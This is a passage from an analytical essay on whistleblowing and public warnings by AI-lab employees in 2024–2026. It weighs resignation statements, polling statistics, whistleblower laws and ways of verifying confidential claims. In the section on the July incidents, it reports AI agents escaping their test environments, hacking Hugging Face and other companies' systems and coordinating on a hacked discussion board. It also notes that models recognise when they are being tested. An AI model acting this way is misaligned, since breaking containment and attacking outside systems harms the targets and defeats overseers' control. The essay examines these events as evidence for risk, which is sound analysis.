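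They would then need to write down what each warning claimed before checking what happened, ideally using people who did not know the outcome. Otherwise, one person could score Leike's posts as a clear success because of the complaint about compute, while another could score them as a single success among several claims that nobody can test. The board's phrase would be just as hard to score, since even an honest executive is sometimes less than candid.

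The count would also need a long deadline. Kahn's report came after four days, but Snowden's documents took two years, and Sutskever's deposition came almost two years after the firing. With a twelve-month deadline, Wyden's warning would count as unresolved. Researchers should report unresolved warnings separately and not add them to the failures.

Even if every warning proved accurate, listeners would not know how much weight to give a new one, because serious failings might be just as common at companies whose former staff gave no warning. To estimate a likelihood ratio, researchers would have to investigate those companies as thoroughly as the ones that drew warnings, and reporters and lawyers rarely do that.

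The last difficulty is that most of the departing researchers who have attracted attention worked at OpenAI, and several were describing the same events, so one bad year at one company could determine the result.

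## What the resignations of 2026 did to public opinion

The warnings that drew the most attention in 2026 came from two researchers who resigned from Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the most safety-minded of the leading AI companies. Both explained publicly, in general terms, why they had left. Jacob Coxon's explanation, the second, drew more than 100 million views overnight, and pollsters questioned thousands of Americans in the weeks that followed. His case is therefore the best chance so far to see how a general warning affects public opinion.

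### Sharma's letter and Coxon's thread

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left in February 2026 with a letter warning that the world was in peril. According to *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI* (2026), an article on the Czech technology site Computertrends, he also pointed to a tension between the company's stated values and commercial pressure inside it. Almost any company with stated values and a product to sell has some such tension, so outsiders could learn little about Anthropic from hearing that it had one.

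Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from an enormous body of text. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, which relays his interview with The Wall Street Journal, says he changed companies because Anthropic had a reputation for taking safety more seriously. On the evening of 8 September he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that he was leaving the industry.

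He began by writing that neither company was acting responsibly, and that both were racing towards a superintelligence that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, from a Turkish newspaper, has a translation of the whole thread. His main claims were these:

- AI systems will soon be superhuman, able to hack anything and to acquire real power and resources.
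- The people building AI sincerely believe that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound reasonable in the press but express fear in private.
- Many people at OpenAI have not absorbed what is at stake. People at Anthropic have, but they think nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must get there first.
- Entering this race is an arrogant gamble that nobody should start from inside a private company.
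- American companies could agree on a pace. Preventing a global race might take costly steps, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

He ended by asking other researchers whether they should keep their heads down or use the moment to demand different conditions.

Sharma had the stronger credentials on safety, since he led a team that worked on it, while Coxon trained models and had been at Anthropic for four months. Yet Sharma's letter seems to have had little lasting effect. When Coxon resigned seven months later, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Anthropic had largely avoided such rebukes, and the Journal counted Coxon among the company's first employees to leave over the risks of AI.

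The speaker's position therefore doesn't explain the difference in attention. Coxon made a blunter accusation and named two companies. He also posted when newspapers were already writing about AI, after a summer of alarming incidents and on the day OpenAI said an unreleased model had solved a famous mathematics problem. Two cases are too few to tell which of these mattered most.

### What Coxon disclosed

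Coxon revealed no secret incident. Most of the thread is forecasts, which anyone could make, and judgements about how companies ought to behave. But only someone who had worked there could report what staff said in private. In the Croatian translation in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, he writes that he himself hears senior people express fear. He named none of them, so outsiders couldn't check this, but any of them could confirm it publicly.

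The fear that AI could cause human extinction was not new. Nolan points to a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. Coxon's version was more alarming because it gave a deadline, "by the end of the decade", whereas the survey asked about the future in general.

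In Axios' *Scoop* the next day, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." This is close to the informative "no" that listeners can hope for when they ask whether a particular incident prompted a warning. An NDA was probably not keeping him from disclosing a scandal at Anthropic. His answer doesn't cover OpenAI, where he had spent most of the three years.

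He also said that models that recognise when they are being tested are now "just a daily fact" of the work, and that there is sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that helps people justify pressing on. These are the kind of minor examples one would expect behind a general judgement, not hints of something worse.

Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic equity is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but not that his forecast is right.

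### The charge of marketing

Sceptics already had a reason to doubt warnings like Coxon's before the resignation. In March, Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argued that calling AI immensely powerful and even dangerous reinforces the idea that only a few companies can build it safely, which helps those companies raise money. Computertrends mentions that the companies are also suspected of wanting to shape coming regulation in their favour. Coxon expected the objection and wrote that this was "not a marketing stunt".

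The charge fits a chief executive much better than it fits him. He said publicly that his employer was behaving irresponsibly, and he had given up the shares that would have gained from any publicity. The charge is more plausible against people who still work at Anthropic, which had filed for a stock market listing in June and, Nolan reported, was aiming for a valuation approaching $2 trillion. But a warning can be useful to a company and still be sincere. If insiders would talk this way even if they weren't afraid, though, their warnings are no evidence of fear.

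In a Politico poll of Americans taken the week after the thread, about half of respondents said AI executives sincerely believe their own warnings that AI could destroy humanity, and 26% called the warnings a marketing strategy, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. The question was about executives, so more respondents might have thought a researcher who had just resigned was sincere.

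Other critics challenged the forecast or its purpose. Computertrends notes that many researchers put the risk of extinction far lower, or at zero, because they do not expect the sudden leap in capability that the forecast assumes. The Daily Wire (2026), a conservative outlet, reviewed Coxon's interviews and concluded that "the pitch is pretty clear": he wanted governments to regulate AI and slow it down. He said so himself on Fox, though his time in pretraining gives him no special authority on international agreements.

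### Colleagues who agreed with him

Two people who still worked at Anthropic soon supported Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science research, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one. According to Computertrends, he considered the risk from present models low.

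Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, said he was speaking only for himself. He wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He also wrote that researchers cannot reliably align these systems and have only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

Their agreement helps some of Coxon's claims far more than others.

| Coxon's claim | What his colleagues added | Support |
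|---|---|---|
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone | Hubinger said that he believes it, and Marks said that senior staff are the most worried | Strong |
| It could happen by the end of the decade | Hubinger's estimate covers the next ten years, to 2036 | Partial |
| Companies continue because they fear less responsible rivals | Marks gave the same reason, along with commercial pressure | Fairly strong |
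| Neither company is acting responsibly | Hubinger said that Anthropic is trying its best | None |

The difference between the two deadlines was easy to miss. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), gives Hubinger's estimate in its summary as an over 10% chance of extinction "this decade", which is considerably more alarming than his actual estimate.

Whether Hubinger provides independent support for Coxon depends on the claim. Hubinger is one of the people building AI, so his report of his own fear is new evidence of what such people believe. It adds much less evidence of the danger itself, because he and Coxon worked at the same company and had probably heard many of the same arguments. If those arguments are wrong, both men are wrong.

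Hubinger's remark about the missing plan may be the most valuable statement in the episode. It concerns the present, comes from someone responsible for the work, and embarrasses his employer. It is also easier to test than anything in Coxon's thread, because Anthropic could refute it by publishing a plan.

### The incidents of July and Amodei's reply

Most of the hard facts that people attached to Coxon's warning came from the companies. In July, OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to have no internet access, broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test and coordinated their actions on a discussion board they had hacked. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies' systems during testing. The two announcements came about a week apart, and both companies said they were pausing some evaluations, according to Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*.

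Coxon called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot, and Marks mentioned models that had "hacked their way out of secure evaluation environments". Neither had to break an NDA, because the events were public. These examples gave readers something specific they could verify, as well as a general fear.

The combination of the break-ins and Coxon's warning is persuasive, partly for good reasons. The break-ins show that companies have failed to contain their models and that such models can attack real targets without being asked to, but they do not show that AI could kill everyone. Anyone the break-ins had already made more worried in July had no reason to count them again when Coxon brought them up in September. The new evidence he offered was his report that people inside were frightened.

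Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then said of his former employee, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," as quoted by paddo. He also published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) described as a call for a slowdown and paddo described as a plan to keep building. In paddo's view, Amodei's agreement meant that "the disagreement was never about the facts".

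That goes a little too far, since whether Anthropic has acted responsibly is partly a question of fact. But it identifies an important difference from 2024. OpenAI's leaders gave Leike a vague reply, and reporters went looking for the figures behind his complaint. Amodei's reply gave reporters no denial to disprove, and the argument moved to what companies and governments should do. His agreement adds less evidence than Hubinger's, because he had often spoken of these dangers before and the accusation of marketing is more plausible in his case.

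### How many people the warning reached

The Associated Press reported that Coxon's posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight". Axios gave a figure of over 115 million a day after the thread, but described it as views rather than people. By 13 September, paddo's figure for the posts was 169 million, 28 times his figure for Leike's resignation, which implies about 6 million for the latter.

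View counts overstate how many people read a post, because they can include the same person several times and many people scroll past. The comparison with Leike is also loose, because far more people were following AI news by September 2026. Still, even a tenth of the lowest figure would be a huge audience for a researcher whom hardly anyone had heard of the day before.

### The autumn polls

The table shows five of the polls that asked Americans about AI in the weeks after the thread. The Reuters/Ipsos figures come from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, the Politico figures from The Blaze, and the AP-NORC figures from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The other two polls are CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

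| Poll | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Politico | Same | Pause development or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| CBS News | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Harm from AI, and its pace | Most worry that models will act on their own to harm people; more support for slowing than for stopping |
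| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September, 1,277 adults | Effect of AI on society | 39% negative, 11% positive |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Same | Slowing AI development | 55% a good thing, 13% a bad thing |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September, adults nationwide | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October, adults nationwide | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

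Americans were plainly worried that autumn. To credit Coxon with any of it, one would have to know how worried they had been before.

The Reuters/Ipsos poll gives the most direct comparison, because it had asked the same question in August. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% to 39%, the highest since the question began in March. But two random samples differ somewhat even if nobody changes their mind. The usual measure of this is the standard error of the difference:

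SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes. If the August sample was about as large as the September one, the standard error is √(0.39 × 0.61/1277 + 0.36 × 0.64/1277), or about 1.9 points. The three-point rise is about 1.6 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about two for statistical significance. If opinion had not changed, samples of this size would still differ by three points or more about one time in nine.

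The rise may be real, but the poll is compatible with anything from a fall of one point to a rise of seven. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of three points, a pollster would need about 4,000 people in each wave.

If the rise was real and the thread caused all of it, the thread persuaded three per cent of American adults. That is about 8 million people, or one for every 14 of the 115 million views that Axios reported. This would be a remarkable result for seven posts, but far fewer than 100 million people.

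Other comparisons gave different results. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% said AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, little changed from March even though the break-ins, the thread and the essay all came in between. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), YouGov's report on its poll of 18–21 September, showed more change. The two results needn't conflict, because Quinnipiac's question about daily life could easily miss a new fear of extinction.

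### Worry before September

Most of the worry in these polls was there long before Coxon resigned. In a 2023 poll reported in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. In December 2025, 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development over rapid progress, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. In May 2026, 71% told YouGov (2026) that AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% in the AP-NORC poll taken after the thread.

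That doesn't mean worry fell, because the pollsters and their methods differed. Wording alone can change a result a lot. In August 2025, 47% of people in another Reuters/Ipsos poll agreed that AI was bad for humanity, as Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited* reported. A year later, after much worse news, only 39% said it was having a negative effect on society.

Politico's headline figure of 63%, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, is also hard to interpret because it combines everyone who called the risk almost certain, significant or moderate. "Moderate" is vague in the strict sense, like Leike's "backseat". One person might use it for a 2% chance and another for a 40% chance. Jain's (2026) *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters had said in late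 May and early June that extinction because of AI was likely. It is unclear whether that shows more or less concern than Politico's 63%, because a moderate risk need not be a likely one.

Politico also put its questions to more than 2,000 people in each of five other countries. Support for a pause ranged from 45% to 51% across the six countries, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), so Americans, at 48%, were in the middle. If news from American companies had greatly increased support for a pause, one might expect support to be higher in the United States than elsewhere. This is a weak test, though, because newspapers from Zagreb to Istanbul had translated Coxon's posts.

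### Separating the causes

Even a clear rise in worry would have several possible causes. Within about a week, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a coordinated slowdown, Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced its mathematical result, Hubinger and Marks spoke up, and Amodei published his essay. The July break-ins were still in the news.

Repeated polls could begin to separate these if some were taken after the break-ins became public and before 8 September. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania runs a suitable series, but its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers only two waves, one in February and March and another that ended on 19 July. Both were too early to capture the effect of the summer's disclosures. So was the late June Pew survey reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

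The August Reuters/Ipsos wave is the only known poll in the gap. It came after the July break-ins, so its 36% should already reflect the first shock of that news. If the later three-point rise was real, it would then be due to later events, but Coxon's effect can't be separated from those of Pachocki, Hubinger, Amodei and others in the same period. Separating his effect from Amodei's would have required a poll in the four or five days between the thread and the essay.

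A pollster could also have asked people whether they had heard of Coxon's resignation. In the closest result, 69% of the Reuters/Ipsos sample said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Comparing those people with the rest would not settle much, because people who were already worried are more likely to follow such news. Researchers could learn more from an experiment that randomly assigned people to read the thread, a report on the Hugging Face break-in, or neither.

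Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI might end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Three years of warnings and incidents seem to have had little net effect on conservatives. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) tested the message that people should worry because Musk, Altman and Amodei had issued warnings, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Those three run AI companies, so the result may not apply to someone who has just resigned from one.

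### What lawmakers did

Senator Bernie Sanders responded the day after the thread. Huamani reported that he shared Coxon's concerns and promised a bill to temporarily halt AI development and ban superintelligence. On social media, Sanders wrote that even the people building AI "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". That is accurate, and Hubinger and Marks had just confirmed it publicly. Because his claim was about what insiders believe, he could support it without a leaked document.

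But he had called for AI regulation before Coxon became known, so the thread gave him a better argument for a position he already held. On 15 September he headlined a forum in Washington with Steve Bannon, a far-right former adviser to President Trump. The same day, another senator, Chris Van Hollen, demanded mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime. In Europe, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, backed a more cautious approach to the most powerful models and announced talks with the leading laboratories.

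None of this had become law by late September. The House of Representatives was in recess until November, and Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would help China. The companies' summer pauses were a more immediate change, but they came after the break-ins and before the resignation.

People's beliefs about AI risk are also less closely connected to their political choices than campaigners on either side tend to assume. In its first round of tests, Engagious found that people supported six proposed AI policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. In Jain's poll, a quarter of voters thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct but did not rank it among their two most important issues. A warning that makes these voters somewhat more afraid may do little to change how they vote, but one that moved AI up their list of priorities could matter even if it didn't change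 their estimate of the risk.

### Whether numbers make up for detail

Coxon was far from alone. In July, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter to ask for tools to slow the automation of AI research. Computertrends puts the number of signatories at several thousand and says that the Hugging Face break-in prompted them to sign. Collections of staff testimonies, such as frominside.ai, also contain many general statements.

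A large group of insiders is hard to dismiss as one disgruntled employee. Each signature on their letter is direct evidence for the claim that many people who build AI want it to slow down, although it would help to know how many colleagues read the letter and declined to sign.

Numbers do much less to show that the signatories are right about the danger, because they share sources. Suppose each of them makes an honest estimate of the risk, and the errors in any two estimates have a correlation of ρ. (A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that everyone makes the same error.) Averaging n such estimates is then only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

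n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between signatories' opinions is just 0.1, 1,300 opinions are equivalent to about 10 independent ones, and 130 would have been equivalent to about 9. More signatures could never raise the total above 10, which is 1 divided by the correlation. The correlation may well be higher than 0.1 among people who work in the same few companies and have just read the same reports about the same break-in.

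A joint letter also tends to lose detail as more people sign it, because it has to suit people who know nothing about a particular test and people whose contracts forbid them to mention one. It is likely to be vaguer than what many of the signatories would say alone. Separate testimonies avoid this, since each person can describe what they saw. They are most informative when people from different teams or companies independently report the same kind of event, rather than all citing the same headline.

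## Ways to give details without breaking confidentiality

An insider under a strict NDA can sometimes still tell someone about a particular test. Laws in several countries override such contracts for certain reports, and some other methods need no change in the law. These methods differ in who gets the details and how much of that information reaches the public.

### Reports that a contract cannot forbid

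The table compares the main laws on protected disclosures that might help an employee of an AI company. All are in force except the US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which is still a bill.

| Law | Who it protects | What they may report | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities rule 21F-17 (US) | Anyone | Possible breaches of securities law | The SEC |
| SB 53 (California) | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers, and breaches of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and some colleagues |
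| Section 43J, Employment Rights Act 1996 (UK) | Workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety, and some other failures | The employer, lawyers and official bodies; the public under strict conditions |
| Whistleblower directive (EU) | Current and former workers, and contractors | Breaches of the EU's AI Act, among other laws | The employer and authorities; the public under certain conditions |
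| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Current and former employees, and contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of law, and "substantial and specific" dangers | The employer and the federal government, including Congress |

Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a form that told witnesses not to discuss internal investigations without the legal department's permission. The SEC knew of nobody whom the form had stopped from contacting it. An employee can therefore report the wording of a contract as an offence in itself, as the OpenAI insiders did in 2024. But a skipped safety test concerns the SEC only if the company misled investors about it.

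California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. It protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Leike would probably have qualified, but Coxon, who trained models, might not. The danger must also meet a threshold, which *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

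The protection for reporting breaches of SB 53 itself may be more useful, because large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company promised in its framework to finish all tests before a release, releasing the imaginary Heron model nine days early would be a breach, however small the danger. Giving a safety team too little compute would be a breach only if the company had promised the team compute in its framework.

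In Britain, section 43J makes a contract term void as far as it would prevent a protected disclosure. According to IBTimes UK, to be protected, workers must reasonably believe that the information is in the public interest and tends to show one of the listed failures. Since those failures include dangers to health or safety, a British worker can sometimes report conduct that breaks no law.

British law protects workers who disclose information, but not those who make bare accusations. An employment appeal tribunal illustrated the difference with a hospital: saying that nobody has cleaned the wards for two weeks and that needles were lying around yesterday gives information, while saying only that the hospital is not complying with health and safety requirements makes an allegation. Later judges have made the distinction less strict, but they still require enough facts to show a failure. "Safety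 culture has taken a backseat" might well not qualify. So a British worker may be better protected for giving the details to the right person than for hinting at them in public.

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Someone who reports a breach to the authorities may go public if the authorities take no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. A person may go public immediately if the public is in imminent danger. British law allows disclosure to the press in some similar situations. Of the laws in the table, only these allow the details to reach the public.

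### The American bill and lawful dangers

Senator Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The Act was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

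MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported that the Senate had not begun debating the defence bill, because a vote to start had failed in July. In early December, Eastland wrote in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators might release the final text within days. Only that text would show whether the whistleblower amendment was still in the bill.

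The bill matters because much of what alarms insiders is legal. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI employee who warned the government that a model might break out of its test environment, as one did before reaching Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether current American law would protect that employee, because no single federal law covers all whistleblowers and most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct. The bill would protect the employee if the danger was "substantial and specific", even if the company had broken no law.

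Those words come from the law that protects federal government employees, so courts have already interpreted them. Judges consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen, and what kind it would be. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling The Washington Post in 2003 that she had too few officers, including on a parkway where accidents had risen. She won it back in 2011, after a legal fight over whether she had disclosed a danger of this kind.

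Leike also complained of a shortage, but it is much harder to say when or how a lack of compute would hurt anyone. A court might decide that the danger was too speculative. An employee would have the best case if they could name a model, a weakness and a likely victim, so a law of this kind would still do little to help someone whose warning is a general judgement about a company's culture.

A law against retaliation also helps only people who can prove retaliation. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her objections were not the reason and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove what the reason was, and that people still at the company will notice this.

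Even when these laws work well, most of them send the details to officials. An official may be able to demand the test records and question other staff, which can make a report far easier to verify than a post on X. But the public may hear nothing for years. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish yearly figures on employees' reports under SB 53, combined so that nobody can identify the people involved. The figures will show roughly how often employees reported concerns, but probably not which tests worried them.

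Former employees can also say publicly that they have reported their concerns to an official. This is a modest reason to take their public warning more seriously, because it shows they were willing to give details to someone who could check them. The official may not have agreed with them, however.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six stayed anonymous, including four who still worked at OpenAI. *A Right to Warn* argues that broad confidentiality agreements let employees raise concerns only with their employers, who may be neglecting the problem, and that ordinary whistleblower laws do not help enough because many of the risks are not yet regulated. It therefore asks the companies to make four commitments voluntarily.

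| What they asked companies to do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stop forbidding criticism about risk, or punishing it through vested equity | Largely met at OpenAI and Anthropic. Google has dropped its ban on criticism after leaving, but only for new hires |
| Provide a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | Partly met. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel |
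| Support open criticism, as long as trade secrets are protected | Uneven. Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with Coxon while working at Anthropic, but Liguori said that people at Google feared retaliation |
| Not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed | No leading company is known to have agreed |

The companies have conceded the most on criticism and the least on confidential facts. This fits the fact that dropping a gag clause may cause a company some embarrassment, while loosening an NDA could expose its methods to rivals. It also means that no company has accepted the commitment most likely to make public warnings more specific.

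Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly opposed that request soon after the letter appeared. He thought it would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they saw fit, including some that could be dangerous. He also expected it to damage trust inside the companies. Product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they thought a researcher might later describe the meeting in public, which would leave safety staff with less information to disclose.

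The signatories had anticipated part of Achiam's objection. They accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should first use an anonymous process if an adequate one existed. But they wrote that staff should stay free to go to the public until their company had such a process. No company had one that met their description in June 2024, so the requirement to use it first would not have restrained anyone at the start. Achiam's objection was therefore stronger against the immediate request than against the system the signatories eventually wanted.

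His prediction about meetings is plausible, but it depends on how colleagues expect the right to be used. An engineer has little reason to exclude a researcher from an ordinary product discussion if the engineer thinks the researcher would speak out only about a serious danger that the board had ignored. A company could reduce the fear further by defining which facts staff may disclose and to whom. Silencing people also damages trust. OpenAI's staff were furious to learn about the threat to their equity, and presumably at least some trusted their managers less afterwards.

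### William Saunders's testimony

William Saunders, one of the signatories, soon showed how specific a public warning could be. He had worked at OpenAI for three years, partly on the Superalignment team, before resigning in February 2024. On 17 September he told a public hearing of a US Senate subcommittee that for long periods while he was at OpenAI, weaknesses in its security would have allowed him or "hundreds of other engineers" to bypass the access controls and steal its most advanced AI systems, including GPT-4.

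Steven Adler worked on OpenAI's safety team for four years. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, quotes him as saying that "AI companies aren't taking your safety seriously enough". He too speaks from direct experience, but unlike Saunders he doesn't identify a fault in this statement.

| Part of the warning | Saunders | Adler |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Weak access controls left models open to theft by staff | Companies did not take safety seriously enough |
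| When | Long periods during his three years at OpenAI | – |
| Which system | GPT-4 and other advanced models | – |
| Who was responsible | OpenAI | AI companies in general |
| Who could confirm it | Hundreds of engineers, and anyone with the security records | Nobody in particular |

Saunders did not give dates, explain how the theft would have worked, or claim that anyone had stolen a model. Explaining the method would have helped thieves if OpenAI had not fixed the fault, and senators did not need to know it to ask what the company had done. His testimony shows that a speaker can withhold the most sensitive details and still make a claim that others could prove false.

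By testifying, Saunders also took less legal risk than someone posting the same sentence on X. A company that sued a former employee for answering senators' questions would look as if it were hiding something from Congress, and a court might refuse to enforce the contract. But most insiders are never invited to testify. A more specific claim also proves less about the company as a whole. Saunders's claim was about whether people could steal a model, so it doesn't show whether the model was dangerous or whether OpenAI tested it properly.

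### Public documents and better questions

People bound by confidentiality can still be precise about what the company has published. In March 2025, Brundage disputed OpenAI's account of how it had released GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. OpenAI attributed its caution in 2019 to an outdated way of thinking about AI. Brundage replied that OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, much like its current approach. Anyone can check his account against OpenAI's posts from 2019.

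He had worked on that release, so he knew which documents mattered. Insiders can often add this knowledge to a public record. An outsider could read a hundred pages of safety reports without noticing the sentence that a former employee would turn to first. Once the insider points it out, readers can check the argument for themselves, and the insider's credibility matters much less.

Pointing to a company's published documents fails if the company has never published anything on the subject. Companies may also publish less, or write more vaguely, if former staff keep comparing what the companies promised with what they did. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish their frameworks. The choice of document can also be a hint. Under a contract as broad as OpenAI's, which covered "anything relating to" confidential information, a company might complain that a former employee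 pointed to a page because of something secret.

When the details aren't public, an insider can suggest a question for someone with more power to ask. When senators asked about the 20% pledge in 2024, Kwon could answer without saying how much compute any team had received. Someone who knew that OpenAI set its compute budgets every quarter could have proposed a better question: "What share of the company's compute did the Superalignment team request, and what share did it receive, in each quarter since July 2023?"

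A good question identifies exactly which fact is missing, but suggesting it reveals nothing about the answer. In the Heron example, a former employee could advise a regulator to ask when each model was released and when its tests ended. Asking about all the models avoids pointing to Heron. The company's reply would be on the record, and executives who lie to Congress or federal investigators risk prosecution.

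But a regulator may lack the power to demand an answer, or the technical knowledge to notice an evasive one. Clapper gave Wyden a false answer at a public hearing, and it took a leak to expose it. An unanswered question is also weak evidence, because anyone can ask whether a company finished its tests. Readers who treat the question as an accusation are still relying on a hint.

### A checker who reports only the verdict

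An insider may have documents that prove their warning but cannot be published. An outside party could examine them and publish only a conclusion, such as "The company released this model before completing its own tests." Readers would get a specific claim and some assurance that it was true.

How much weight a checker's confirmation deserves depends on how often the checker makes mistakes. In the earlier worked example, a vague warning from a respected researcher raised the probability of a serious failing from 10% to about 24%. If a checker confirms 90% of true claims and only 10% of false ones, confirmation raises it further, to about 74%, so a competent checker can add more than the original warning did. If a more credulous checker confirms 90% of true claims but also 45% of false ones, confirmation raises the probability only to about 39%.

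Getting the evidence to the checker is difficult in practice. An NDA usually forbids an employee to give documents to a friendly expert as well as to a reporter. The checker would need to be an official body legally allowed to receive them, or someone the company has given access. A lawyer can advise an employee in confidence on which of these routes is open, but cannot publish the documents for them. A service called Third Opinion partly avoids the problem by letting employees of AI companies put questions to independent experts without disclosing confidential material. It can help employees decide whether their worries are reasonable, but the experts cannot confirm facts they have not seen.

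Checkers appointed by the company have access to confidential evidence, but their independence is open to doubt. After Altman's return, OpenAI's board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review his dismissal. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, far more evidence than any journalist had. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's conclusions in March 2024, but not the report. The public learned that the firm did not think Altman's conduct required his removal, but could not see which accusations it had considered or how it had weighed them.

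Readers may also think a short verdict covers more than it does. For example, the inspector general's finding on Grusch's complaint was not about alien craft. To make a verdict useful, the checker would state the exact claim, which records they saw, and which parts remained unresolved.

Regular audits would avoid some of these problems, because checks would not depend on the company choosing to hire someone after a scandal. An auditor already inside the company could compare an employee's account with the records within days. In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives released a draft bill that would require independent safety audits and whistleblower protections, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that by December one of them was reworking it to add audits of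 AI systems that help to build new ones. Congress had not passed the bill, however, and auditors whom companies pay have a reason to keep their clients happy.

### Anonymous caveats on company statements

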